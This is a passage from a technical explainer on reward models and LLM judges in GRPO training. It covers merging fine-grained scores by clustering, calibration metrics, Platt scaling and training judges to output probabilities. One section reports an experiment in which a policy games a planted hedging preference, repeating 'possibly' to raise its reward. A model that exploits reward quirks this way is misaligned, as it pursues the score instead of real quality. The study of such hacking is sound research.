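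Overlap between criteria also reduces the number of scores that occur. If all nine verdicts always agreed, the reward would be either 0 or 19 points, however the points were divided among the criteria. Partial overlap is common. For a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, Fu and colleagues' method produced one criterion for acknowledging that covering every company is impractical and another for acknowledging that the request is too broad. Each has a weight of 3, so a single sentence in the answer can earn 6 points. Fu and colleagues remove only criteria with identical wording, reasoning that repeated concerns may be important.

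The same example shows that a list with many levels can reward the wrong thing. A list written from a single general perspective gave points for covering every company, and an answer that briefly described a few famous ones passed. Fu and colleagues ask the model to write criteria from five perspectives, including those of a user, a domain expert and an educator. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using GRPO with each kind of list. The model trained with five perspectives scored 1.7 points higher than the one trained with a single perspective on BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks, and 3.4 points higher on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations. These gains alone don't show that finer scores are better, because the extra perspectives add new considerations as well as levels.

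Using separate criteria also requires more verdicts from the judge. With three to seven criteria from each of five perspectives, a rollout needs 15 to 35 verdicts before removing duplicates. At 20 verdicts per rollout, the small training run with 256 rollouts per step would need 5,120 per step, although each can be a single token.

### When equal answers get different scores

A developer with fine-grained scores can still choose to ignore some of the differences between them. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for merging scores, using the example prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Six people won the singles and doubles titles they consider, so six names are equally correct. Skywork V1, a widely used scalar reward model, gave these names very different scores. The last column of the table shows the GRPO advantages if five rollouts each gave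 one of these names.

| Answer | Title | Skywork V1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | men's singles | −1.3 | +1.09 |
| Barbora Strýcová | women's doubles | −1.7 | +1.04 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | women's doubles | −8.2 | +0.14 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | men's doubles | −15.4 | −0.86 |
| Robert Farah | men's doubles | −19.3 | −1.40 |

Training would make the policy less likely to name Farah, who won the doubles title with Cabal. Farah's score was lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

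Benchmarks rarely reveal this problem because they usually contain one better answer and ask whether the reward model ranks it first. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore separate two abilities. Let $u(a)$ be the true quality class of answer $a$, a whole number that is the same for all equally good answers, and let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance below which a difference in reward counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer gets a clearly higher reward, and specificity is the probability that equally good answers tie:

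$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. In the Wimbledon example, with two wrong names included and a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 correctly separated 10 of the 12 pairs with one right and one wrong name, but tied only 4 of the 16 pairs of equally correct names. ArmoRM did worse on both, separating 7 and tying 3.

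Better ranking doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the reward is

$$r(a) = s\,u(a) + d + \eta(a)$$

where $s$ is the distance between neighbouring classes, $d$ is a constant and $\eta(a)$ is an error between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The error can never lift an answer above one from a better class, so the reward ranks all unequal answers correctly. But two equal answers have different errors and almost never get the same reward. With zero tolerance, discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero.

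A tolerance helps only up to a point. If the errors are uniformly distributed and $\epsilon$ is measured in units of $s$, the difference between two errors has a triangular distribution, which gives

$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$$

for neighbouring classes. At $\epsilon = 1/3$ these are 94% and 56%, and at $\epsilon = 2/3$ they are 78% and 89%. The average of the two never exceeds 5/6. If there are only two classes, a fixed threshold halfway between them gives 100% on both, because every answer falls on the correct side.

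The threshold has to fall between classes, however, because one that runs through the middle of a class separates half of all equal pairs. Real errors can also be large enough for the classes to overlap. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $s/2$, the raw reward ranks 92% of unequal pairs correctly and reverses 8%. A threshold at the midpoint ranks 71% correctly, ties 27% and reverses 2.5%, and it ties 73% of equal pairs. Merging thus removes most of the reversals but also many correct rankings. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of discriminative ability and specificity still rises at every tolerance below $s$, but this average weights both equally, which may not suit a given training run.

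### Merging scores by clustering

In practice, nobody knows the classes or the thresholds. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with a method called reward clustering, which needs no further training of the reward model. It starts by running the model four times on each answer with 2% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The spread of the four rewards is used to estimate the model's uncertainty.

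The program then treats the rewards as normally distributed and computes, for every pair, the probability that they differ by less than a chosen width $\Delta$:

$$P(|r_i - r_j| < \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - (\mu_i - \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation for answer $i$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The program merges answers into clusters so that the probability for every pair within a cluster exceeds a minimum $p^*$. It then ranks the clusters by mean reward and assigns them consecutive whole numbers, which become the rewards for their members.

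Suppose three answers have mean rewards of 12, 8.5 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that $\Delta = 5$ and $p^* = 0.6$. The probability is 0.86 for the first two answers, 0.64 for the last two, and 0.02 for the first and third. Each neighbouring pair could merge, but all three can't share a cluster. The program merges the closest pair, so the first two answers get a 1 and the third gets a 0. The second and third answers also qualified as equal, so the boundary between them is partly arbitrary. Like win counts, the consecutive numbers discard the distances between clusters.

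Viswanathan and colleagues chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ separately for each reward model, using 13 handwritten prompts with known groups of equal answers. The width $\Delta$ ranged from 0.08 for ArmoRM to 10 for the Skywork models, whose scores spread much further. During training, clustering lowered throughput from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute.

### Evidence for merging

RewardBench 2, a collection of answers for testing reward models, has a subset called Ties, where a prompt can have several correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all the correct answers to a prompt as equal to one another, and did the same for the wrong answers. They set the tolerance for each prompt to a tenth of the spread of its rewards. The table gives percentages before and after clustering.

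| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Official Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

For every model, specificity rose but the official score fell. That score gives a weight of 0.6 to the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscores every wrong one. Merging one correct answer with one wrong answer is enough to fail a prompt, and for GRM this share fell from 83% to 35%. The rest of the score rewards a gap between correct and wrong answers larger than the spread among the correct ones, so an oversensitive model can still do well on it if the gap is wide.

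The improvement for Skywork V1 is also less certain than it appears in the table. In an appendix on the number of dropout runs, the default setting has a specificity of 43.6%, close to the raw model's 42.4%. A simpler way to merge rewards, splitting them at the median, raised specificity to about 60% for all models but lowered discriminative ability to about 67%.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether merging prevents reward hacking by training a reward model to have a harmless-looking preference for hedging words such as "possibly". Most of its training pairs contrasted an answer that followed precise instructions with one that didn't. In the other 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one hedged. They then trained policies on the raw and the clustered rewards.

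With 20% hedging pairs, the policy trained on raw rewards first improved at following instructions and then got worse as it learned to hedge. After 112 steps, it answered a riddle whose answer is a casino by repeating "possibly" in clause after clause. The policy trained on clustered rewards settled on a plain answer to the riddle by step 64 and kept it. Clipping extreme rewards, another common remedy, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

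The theory predicts this result. When all eight rollouts follow the instructions, hedging is the main remaining difference, and GRPO amplifies it. Merging the levels gives these rollouts the same score. However, the experiment made the unwanted preference weaker than the wanted one. If a judge's preference for long answers outweighed a real difference in quality, clustering would keep that preference as a separate level.

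The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts, half of them real user requests. It used four existing reward models and two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, with three runs of each combination. Tests on mathematics and instruction following gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Clustering was better in 10 and not significantly worse in any.

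Viswanathan and colleagues count a difference as significant when the two results are more than about one standard deviation apart, so that their error ranges don't overlap. This test is lenient with three runs, but chance alone would produce only about one such result in each direction among 24 comparisons. The test can also miss serious failures, as the results show on MATH, where the starting model scored 47.2.

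| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw → clustered | Strong penalty, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 → 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 → 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 → 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 → 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 → 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 → 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 → 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 → 45.1 ± 1.5 |

With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, the average fell by 18 points after clustering because one run learned to answer the examples in the prompt instead of the question. This failure made the error range so wide that the drop isn't significant. Clustering may not have caused the failure, since it also happened in runs with raw rewards, but three runs are too few to tell.

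Clustering produced its largest gains by limiting the damage that training did to the policy. With ArmoRM, and with GRM under the weak penalty, it brought the policy closer to its original score but not above it. With the Skywork models, which worked better as rewards on MATH, the gains were at most 1.6 points.

All of this evidence comes from experiments with scalar reward models, one starting model and GRPO, so applying it to a judge's expected scores is an inference. Those scores are also continuous and can separate equally good answers, so the argument applies to them, but the size of the effect may differ. A judge that writes critiques doesn't need dropout, because its repeated scores already show how uncertain it is. Merging is unnecessary if a judge's written scores already tie too often.

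### Variance that tracks quality

Merging seems to conflict with the result of Razin and colleagues that a reward with low variance teaches slowly. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters. The reward variance on a prompt splits into differences between quality classes and differences within them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid u]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid u)\big]$$

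Only the first part can help the policy learn to write better answers. In the model with two classes and uniform errors, the first part equals $s^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers in the better class, and the second part equals $s^2/12$. The second part, which is irrelevant to quality, makes up a quarter of the variance when half of the answers are good, nearly two thirds when 95% are good, and all of it when every answer is good. The same reward model therefore trains the policy less effectively as the policy improves, and merging becomes more useful.

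The two positions are compatible, because Razin and colleagues don't claim that any variance will help. Whether to keep or merge fine differences in score depends on whether they track quality. The Wimbledon example is a clear case for merging, since a name is either right or wrong. Essays may not fall into a few classes of equal quality, because readers might find one only slightly better than another. A program that merged their scores would remove a difference the policy could have learned from. If it merged the scores of 8.00 and 8.35 for the two explanations of the blue sky, the policy would get no credit for mentioning violet light. Viswanathan and colleagues accept that merging may slow learning and limit the best performance a policy can reach.

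### Testing a judge on equally good answers

A developer can test which case applies with a dozen prompts, collecting four answers known to be equally good and two that are clearly worse for each. The equally good answers can be different correct answers to the same question, or versions of one answer that differ only in tone or in the order of points. The differences should resemble those between the policy's own rollouts. If the judge scores each answer four times, the test takes 288 judgements and provides 72 equal pairs and 96 unequal ones.

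Repeated scores of the same answer show the judge's noise. Any further difference between the averages of equal answers is a stable preference that has nothing to do with quality. With $n$ scores per answer, the variance of those averages is

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the stable preference and $\sigma_e$ that of the noise. Suppose that the repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the averages of equal answers have one of 0.5, and good answers beat worse ones by 1.5 points on average. Then $\sigma_b^2 = 0.25 - 0.16 = 0.09$, so the stable preference has a standard deviation of only 0.3.

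Most of the spread among equal answers is therefore noise, and more judgements would reduce it. With four judgements per rollout, the merging width has to be about 1.4 points to cover 95% of equal pairs, but that would also merge many good answers with worse ones. With sixteen, a width of 1.0 is enough and preserves more of the real differences. The developer should check the chosen width on prompts that were not used to choose it. If the stable preference were as large as the 1.5-point gap, neither averaging nor merging would help, and the developer would have to change the judge or its instructions.

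## Measuring and correcting calibration

A judge can score equally good answers equally and still score all of them far too high. To detect this, a developer needs answers whose quality can be established without the judge, such as solutions to mathematics problems with known results, and a measure of how far the judge's scores are from that quality.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

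Suppose that a judge gives 100 answers a score of 0.8 and that 65 of them are correct. As probabilities, these scores miss by 0.15. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such misses over the whole scale. A program sorts the answers into bins by score, usually ten bins of width 0.1, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ the number of answers in total, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}$ the average score. If the same judge gives another 100 answers a 0.3 and 35 are correct, the second bin misses by 0.05 and the ECE is 0.10.

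ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. It also depends on the bins, because an overrated answer and an underrated one cancel out if they fall into the same bin. Even a perfectly calibrated judge rarely gets an ECE of zero on a finite sample. If each of 100 answers has an 80% chance of being correct, the share that are correct will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.03.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the 100 answers with a 0.8, it is $0.65 \times 0.2^2 + 0.35 \times 0.8^2 = 0.25$. Scores of 0.65 would have given 0.2275, which is lower by exactly $0.15^2$. In general, with $q(s)$ as the share of correct answers among those with score $s$ and $y$ as the result,

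$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(s-q(s))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[q(s)(1-q(s))\big]$$

The term with $s - q(s)$ is zero for a calibrated judge. The other term is small only if the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so random scores give 0.5 on average. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.4, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

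The next table applies all three measures to invented judges that grade 200 answers, half of them correct.

| Judge | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Gives correct answers 0.95 and wrong ones 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Gives 0.8 to 100 answers (80 correct) and 0.2 to the rest (20 correct) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The constant guess has no calibration error because its one score equals the overall success rate. The judge with the worst calibration error would be the best reward here. It gives every correct answer one score and every wrong answer another, so GRPO would compute the same advantages as it would from an answer key.

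### Calibration where no answer is correct

Because an essay has no answer key, *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the judge's target by people's preferences. For two answers A and B, the target $p^*$ is the probability that a random member of some population prefers B. A judge is calibrated if, for example, people prefer B in 70% of the cases where it outputs 0.7. If 70% of people prefer B and the judge outputs 0.99, it agrees with the majority but is overconfident.

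This definition requires the developer to choose a population, since physicists and schoolchildren may split differently over the two explanations of the blue sky. It also measures how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. If 95% of readers find the explanation with violet light slightly better, the calibrated score is 0.95, even though the difference in quality is small.

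An output of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because people may be divided, or they may agree and the judge can't tell which answer they favour. A judge that outputs 0.5 in both cases can still be perfectly calibrated. Li and colleagues therefore also report the mean squared error between the judge's output and $p^*$, which is zero only if the two match on every pair.

The same idea applies to ratings. An expected score of 8.35 is calibrated if human ratings of the answers with that score average 8.35.

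### Which properties the update uses

Calibration error is computed over all prompts, but GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose a judge scores answers only by how hard the prompt is. It gives every answer 0.9 on easy prompts, where 90% are correct, and 0.3 on hard ones, where 30% are. Its calibration error is zero and, with equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, its AUROC is 0.81. Yet all answers in a group get the same score, so the policy learns nothing. A developer should compute AUROC separately for each group that contains both correct and wrong answers, and average the results.

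The next table shows how changes in the scores affect the update. The last column is for algorithms that subtract one baseline from all rewards in a batch instead of subtracting each group's own mean.

| Change in the judge's scores | GRPO | Without the division | Baseline shared across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers in a group swap places | different update | different update | different update |
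| One gap in a group grows relative to the others | different update | different update | different update |
| All gaps in a group grow by the same factor | no effect | larger step | larger step |
| All scores on one prompt rise equally | no effect | no effect | more noise |

Order and relative spacing within a group therefore always matter, but comparability across prompts matters only with a shared baseline.

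Suppose two answers to a hard prompt are correct with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and two answers to an easy prompt with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9. The judge scores the easy prompt's answers accurately but the hard prompt's answers 0.4 too high, so the scores are 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.75. Subtracting this mean gives the answer with probability 0.4 an advantage of +0.05 and the one with probability 0.7 an advantage of −0.05. Accurate scores would have given them −0.15 and +0.15. Subtracting each prompt's own mean instead gives advantages of −0.1 and +0.1 on both prompts, whether or not the hard prompt's scores are too high.

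Over many samples, this error cancels out even with a shared baseline. A constant $c$ added to every score on a prompt contributes $c\sum_y \pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y) = c\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y)$ to the expected gradient, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. In a single step, however, the policy has sampled only a few answers to the prompt, and a judge that scores too high makes all of them more likely at the expense of the answers the policy did not sample.

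Scores also need to be comparable across prompts for decisions outside the policy update. If the judge scores some prompts too high, a developer who drops all prompts with an average score below 0.2 will keep some that the model cannot solve.

### How an overconfident gap changes the trained policy

Many training runs include a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the objective for a prompt is

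$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $D$ the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At the optimum, $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ must be the same for every answer, since the policy could otherwise gain by shifting a little probability from one answer to another. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

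where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by an exponential function of the gap between their rewards. If two answers are correct with probabilities 0.80 and 0.50, the gap is 0.30, but an overconfident judge that scores them 0.99 and 0.50 widens it to 0.49.

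| $\beta$ | Factor for a gap of 0.30 | Factor for a gap of 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.63 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 134 |
| 0.05 | 403 | 18,034 |

If the reference policy writes the worse answer 50 times as often as the better one, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the better answer should end up with 29% of their combined probability. The overconfident judge raises this to 73%. If the judge were equally overconfident about a wrong answer, the policy would move just as strongly towards it.

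Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. On this reading, an overconfident judge overstates the strength of the evidence.

If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is correct and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy is $\pi_0(y)$ times that probability, divided by $Z$. By Bayes' theorem, if the scores are calibrated, this is exactly the distribution of the reference policy's correct answers. The odds between the two answers change by a factor of 1.6, or 1.98 with the overconfident scores. Using the probability itself as the reward with $\beta = 0.1$ changes the odds much more, so errors in the gap between the scores have a larger effect.

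A developer can easily correct uniform overconfidence by increasing the penalty coefficient $\beta$, because multiplying every reward by the same factor has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that factor. But no single value of $\beta$ corrects a judge that exaggerates some reward gaps more than others.

Without a penalty, the sizes of the gaps between rewards don't affect the optimal policy. Korbak and colleagues show that this policy writes only the answer with the highest reward, even if other answers are nearly as good. The gaps still affect how quickly training reaches that policy.

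Real runs seldom reach either optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run at a chosen distance from the reference policy, and argues that the exact Bayesian result probably doesn't hold in that case. GRPO's division also changes the objective by rescaling the gaps on each prompt separately. The factors of 20 and 134 therefore illustrate the target's sensitivity to the gap and don't predict the result of a run of a few hundred steps.

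### Platt scaling

A developer can correct the scores without changing the judge. Platt scaling converts a score to log-odds, applies a straight line, and converts the result back:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

The developer uses a sample with known results to choose the $a$ and $b$ that minimise the average of $-\log s'$ for correct answers and $-\log(1-s')$ for wrong ones. At the minimum, the average corrected score equals the share of correct answers in the sample. An $a$ below 1 pulls the scores towards the middle, and a negative $b$ lowers them. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that leaves out $b$.

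With $a = 0.7$ and $b = -0.8$, a score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which become $0.7 \times 2.94 - 0.8 = 1.26$, or a probability of 0.78. The table shows this correction for a group of three rollouts.

| Raw score | Corrected score | GRPO advantage before | GRPO advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.78 | +1.16 | +1.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.54 | +0.12 | −0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.37 | −1.28 | −1.15 |

The middle rollout changes from slightly good to slightly bad because the correction widens the gap above it and narrows the one below. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from 0.35 to 0.41, even though the judge is now less confident, because the correction moves the scores to the middle of the logistic curve, where it is steepest. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers rises from 33 to 58, so calibration doesn't necessarily make training more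 cautious.

If the reward is the log-odds instead of the probability, Platt scaling only multiplies and shifts it. GRPO cancels both changes, so fitting $a$ and $b$ would be wasted effort. The same is true if each group contains only two distinct scores.

If $a$ is positive, the correction preserves the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same and tied answers remain tied. The correction also applies the same curve to every prompt. If a judge overrates chemistry answers and underrates history answers by the same amount, its pooled scores may look calibrated and the fit may change nothing. Separate curves for each subject would help, but each curve needs enough answers with known results.

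Calibration may improve training only modestly. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's 100-step run, the policy trained on calibrated scores finished 1.3 points higher on MATH500 than one trained on plain softmax scores, but repeated evaluations on that benchmark differed by about a point.

### SCRIBE's lookup table

When a judge has only a few possible scores, a table can replace the curve. In *SCRIBE*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) trained language models to solve problems with tools such as a Python interpreter. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each intermediate step, or subgoal, from 0 to 3 against a rubric for that type of subgoal. For each type, they then counted how often the whole task succeeded after each score and adjusted the rewards to match.

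Suppose tasks succeed 10%, 40%, 78% and 80% of the time after scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on one type of subgoal. The judge's scale puts a 2 clearly below a 3, but the success rates hardly differ, so the table moves the reward for a 2 close to that for a 3. Unlike Platt scaling, the table can adjust each level separately, but every entry needs its own data. Separate tables for 424 clusters of mathematical skills, with four scores each, would have 1,696 entries in total.

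A task's final success is also an imperfect measure of any one step. A flawless step may be followed by a mistake, and a poor step may do no harm on an easy problem. The success rate for each score also depends on the policy that produced the data, and it rises as the policy improves.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 improved from 43.3% to 63.3% on AIME25, a set of competition problems. A baseline that scored individual steps without SCRIBE's skill categories reached 51.7%. Jiang and Ferraro don't report a run without the table, so it is unclear how much the table contributed. In the best run, the corrected scores made up 30% of the reward and the final answer supplied the rest. When the corrected scores made up 70%, accuracy fell to 33.4%, below the starting model.

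### How overconfident judges are

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured judges' confidence in pairwise verdicts. The judges reasoned before deciding which of two answers was better. One method had the judge state its confidence. Another sampled ten judgements and used the share that agreed as the measure of confidence.

The third method was a linear probe, a small regression that predicts from the judge's hidden state at the last token whether the verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues trained the probes to minimise the Brier score on PPE, a collection of answer pairs labelled by human preference or by correctness. The table gives the ECE averaged over six judges, three of which were specially trained as judges.

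| Test set | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| JudgeBench | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| RewardBench | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The judges' stated confidence was generally too high. Agreement between samples was too high for the Llama judges and too low for some others, such as Qwen 32B on JudgeBench. Averaging repeated judgements therefore removes noise but does not produce a calibrated probability. Training models specifically as judges changed their accuracy more than their calibration.

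Stated confidence had a low calibration error on RewardBench because the test is easy for the judges, so high confidence is usually justified. The low error doesn't mean that stated confidence was better at identifying mistakes there. A judge that always states 0.95 has no calibration error on a test where it is right 95% of the time and an error of 0.30 on one where it is right 65% of the time. The probes were underconfident on RewardBench because they had been trained on harder pairs, where lower confidence was justified.

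Despite their low calibration error on JudgeBench, the probes were also weak at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.71 across seven judges. The 0.52, for Llama 8B, was close to chance, so the probe had learned roughly how often the judge was right but not which verdicts were right. Other methods did better for some judges. For GPT-OSS-20B, a measure based on the size of the logits reached 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the probe.

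Probes need one judgement instead of ten, but the developer needs access to the judge's hidden states and to pairs with known results, and may have to refit the probe whenever the judge changes. A probe's output also describes the verdict, so it has to be converted into a reward for each answer. If the probe's confidence in the verdict is $c$, the preferred answer gets $c$ and the other gets $1-c$. Adding up an answer's scores across comparisons gives its expected wins.

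These judges are older open models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest judges of 2026. The measured error also depends heavily on what the score is meant to predict. On RewardBench, Radharapu and colleagues found an ECE of 0.03 for the stated confidence of a prompted Qwen 32B judge. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.27 for an untrained Qwen2.5-32B on the same benchmark, but the test there was whether the model placed single answers in the right quality tier.

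### Training a judge to report probabilities

Li and colleagues trained the judge itself to write a calibrated probability. It reads two answers and outputs the probability $p$ that a person would prefer B. Training then compares $p$ with the choice $y$ of a single annotator, which is 1 for B and 0 for A, and gives the judge a reward of

$$R = 1 - (p-y)^2$$

If a share $p^*$ of people prefers B and the judge outputs $p$, the expected reward is $1 - p^*(1-p^*) - (p-p^*)^2$, which is highest at $p = p^*$. With $p^* = 0.7$, outputs of 0.7, 0.5 and 1 receive average rewards of 0.79, 0.75 and 0.70. The judge therefore learns to report the split from only one opinion per pair, provided it can recognise similar pairs. A logarithmic reward has the same optimum but penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and it worked less well in the experiments.

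The table compares this judge with the untrained model's verdict probabilities, before and after temperature scaling. Agreement is the share of pairs where the judge sided with the majority.

| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, verdict probability | 0.129 | 0.142 | 80.7% |
| The same, temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.122 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained | 0.088 | 0.095 | 87.1% |
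| Qwen-2.5-7B, verdict probability | 0.210 | 0.213 | 73.8% |
| The same, temperature scaling | 0.153 | 0.165 | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | 0.102 | 0.110 | 85.8% |

For Gemma, rescaling with one fitted number reduced the calibration error slightly more than training on 50,000 labels. But training made the judge agree with the majority more often, which rescaling cannot do, and so lowered the Brier score. It also reduced position bias. Qwen's verdict stayed the same 90% of the time when the two answers were swapped, up from 65% before training.

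The preference labels in this experiment came from a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. In the test, the split among ten such labels per pair was treated as the true split. The judges may therefore have learned Gemini's preferences more than human ones. On a separate set with three human annotators per pair, the trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4, but Li and colleagues did not report calibration error for that set.

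For the same total number of labels, judges trained with the squared reward on 50,000 pairs with one label each outperformed those trained to imitate the average of ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs. A developer with a limited budget for human labels may therefore do better to collect one label each for many pairs than several each for fewer pairs.

### Training a judge to give accurate ratings

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, apply a similar objective to ratings of single answers. Reinforcement learning for judges often gives a reward of 1 for the exact rating and 0 for any other, so a 4 is as bad as a 1 when the right rating is 5. *REAL* instead rewards the judge for an expected score close to the target:

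$$r = -\big(\hat y(x,c) - y^*\big)^2 + \lambda\,\log \pi(y^* \mid x,c)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the expected score after critique $c$, $y^*$ is the target rating, and the term with $\lambda$ raises the probability of the target. Suppose the target is 5 and the expected score is 4.99 after one critique and 4.70 after another. The judge would write "5" in both cases, so a reward for exact ratings would treat the critiques equally. The squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.09, so a reward based on squared error favours the first, more useful critique.

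This reward depends on the judge's own probabilities, so the usual gradient is incomplete. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_c[r] = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\,r\,\nabla\log\pi(c \mid x) + \nabla r\,\big]$$

The term with $\log\pi$ makes critiques with a high reward more likely, and $\nabla r$ adjusts the rating that follows a given critique.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge trained this way had an average correlation of 0.679 with the target ratings over four benchmarks, compared with 0.641 with the reward for exact ratings and 0.632 before reinforcement learning. A squared-error reward on the written digit gave 0.634, so the benefit came from using the expected score. Averaging ten critiques raised the correlation from 0.679 to 0.681, which suggests that little noise between critiques remained.

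In theory, minimizing the squared error makes the judge's expected score calibrated, because the error is lowest when that score equals the average target given everything the judge has read and written. The experiments don't test calibration directly. Correlation would stay the same if every score were two points too high. The typical error fell from 1.10 to 0.97 points, but it combines miscalibration with other inaccuracy. The correlations also pool different prompts, as the earlier comparisons of scales did.

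Chen and colleagues trained a judge without any target ratings. Their Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM) reads one answer at a time, writes no critique, and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. Training needs only pairs with a preferred answer and maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the other:

$$P(y_a \succ y_b) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_a(s) \sum_{t<s} p_b(t)$$

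In the earlier example of the two explanations of the sky, this is the 41.5% chance that Answer 2 gets the higher rating. Ties count as failures, so training moves the two distributions apart.

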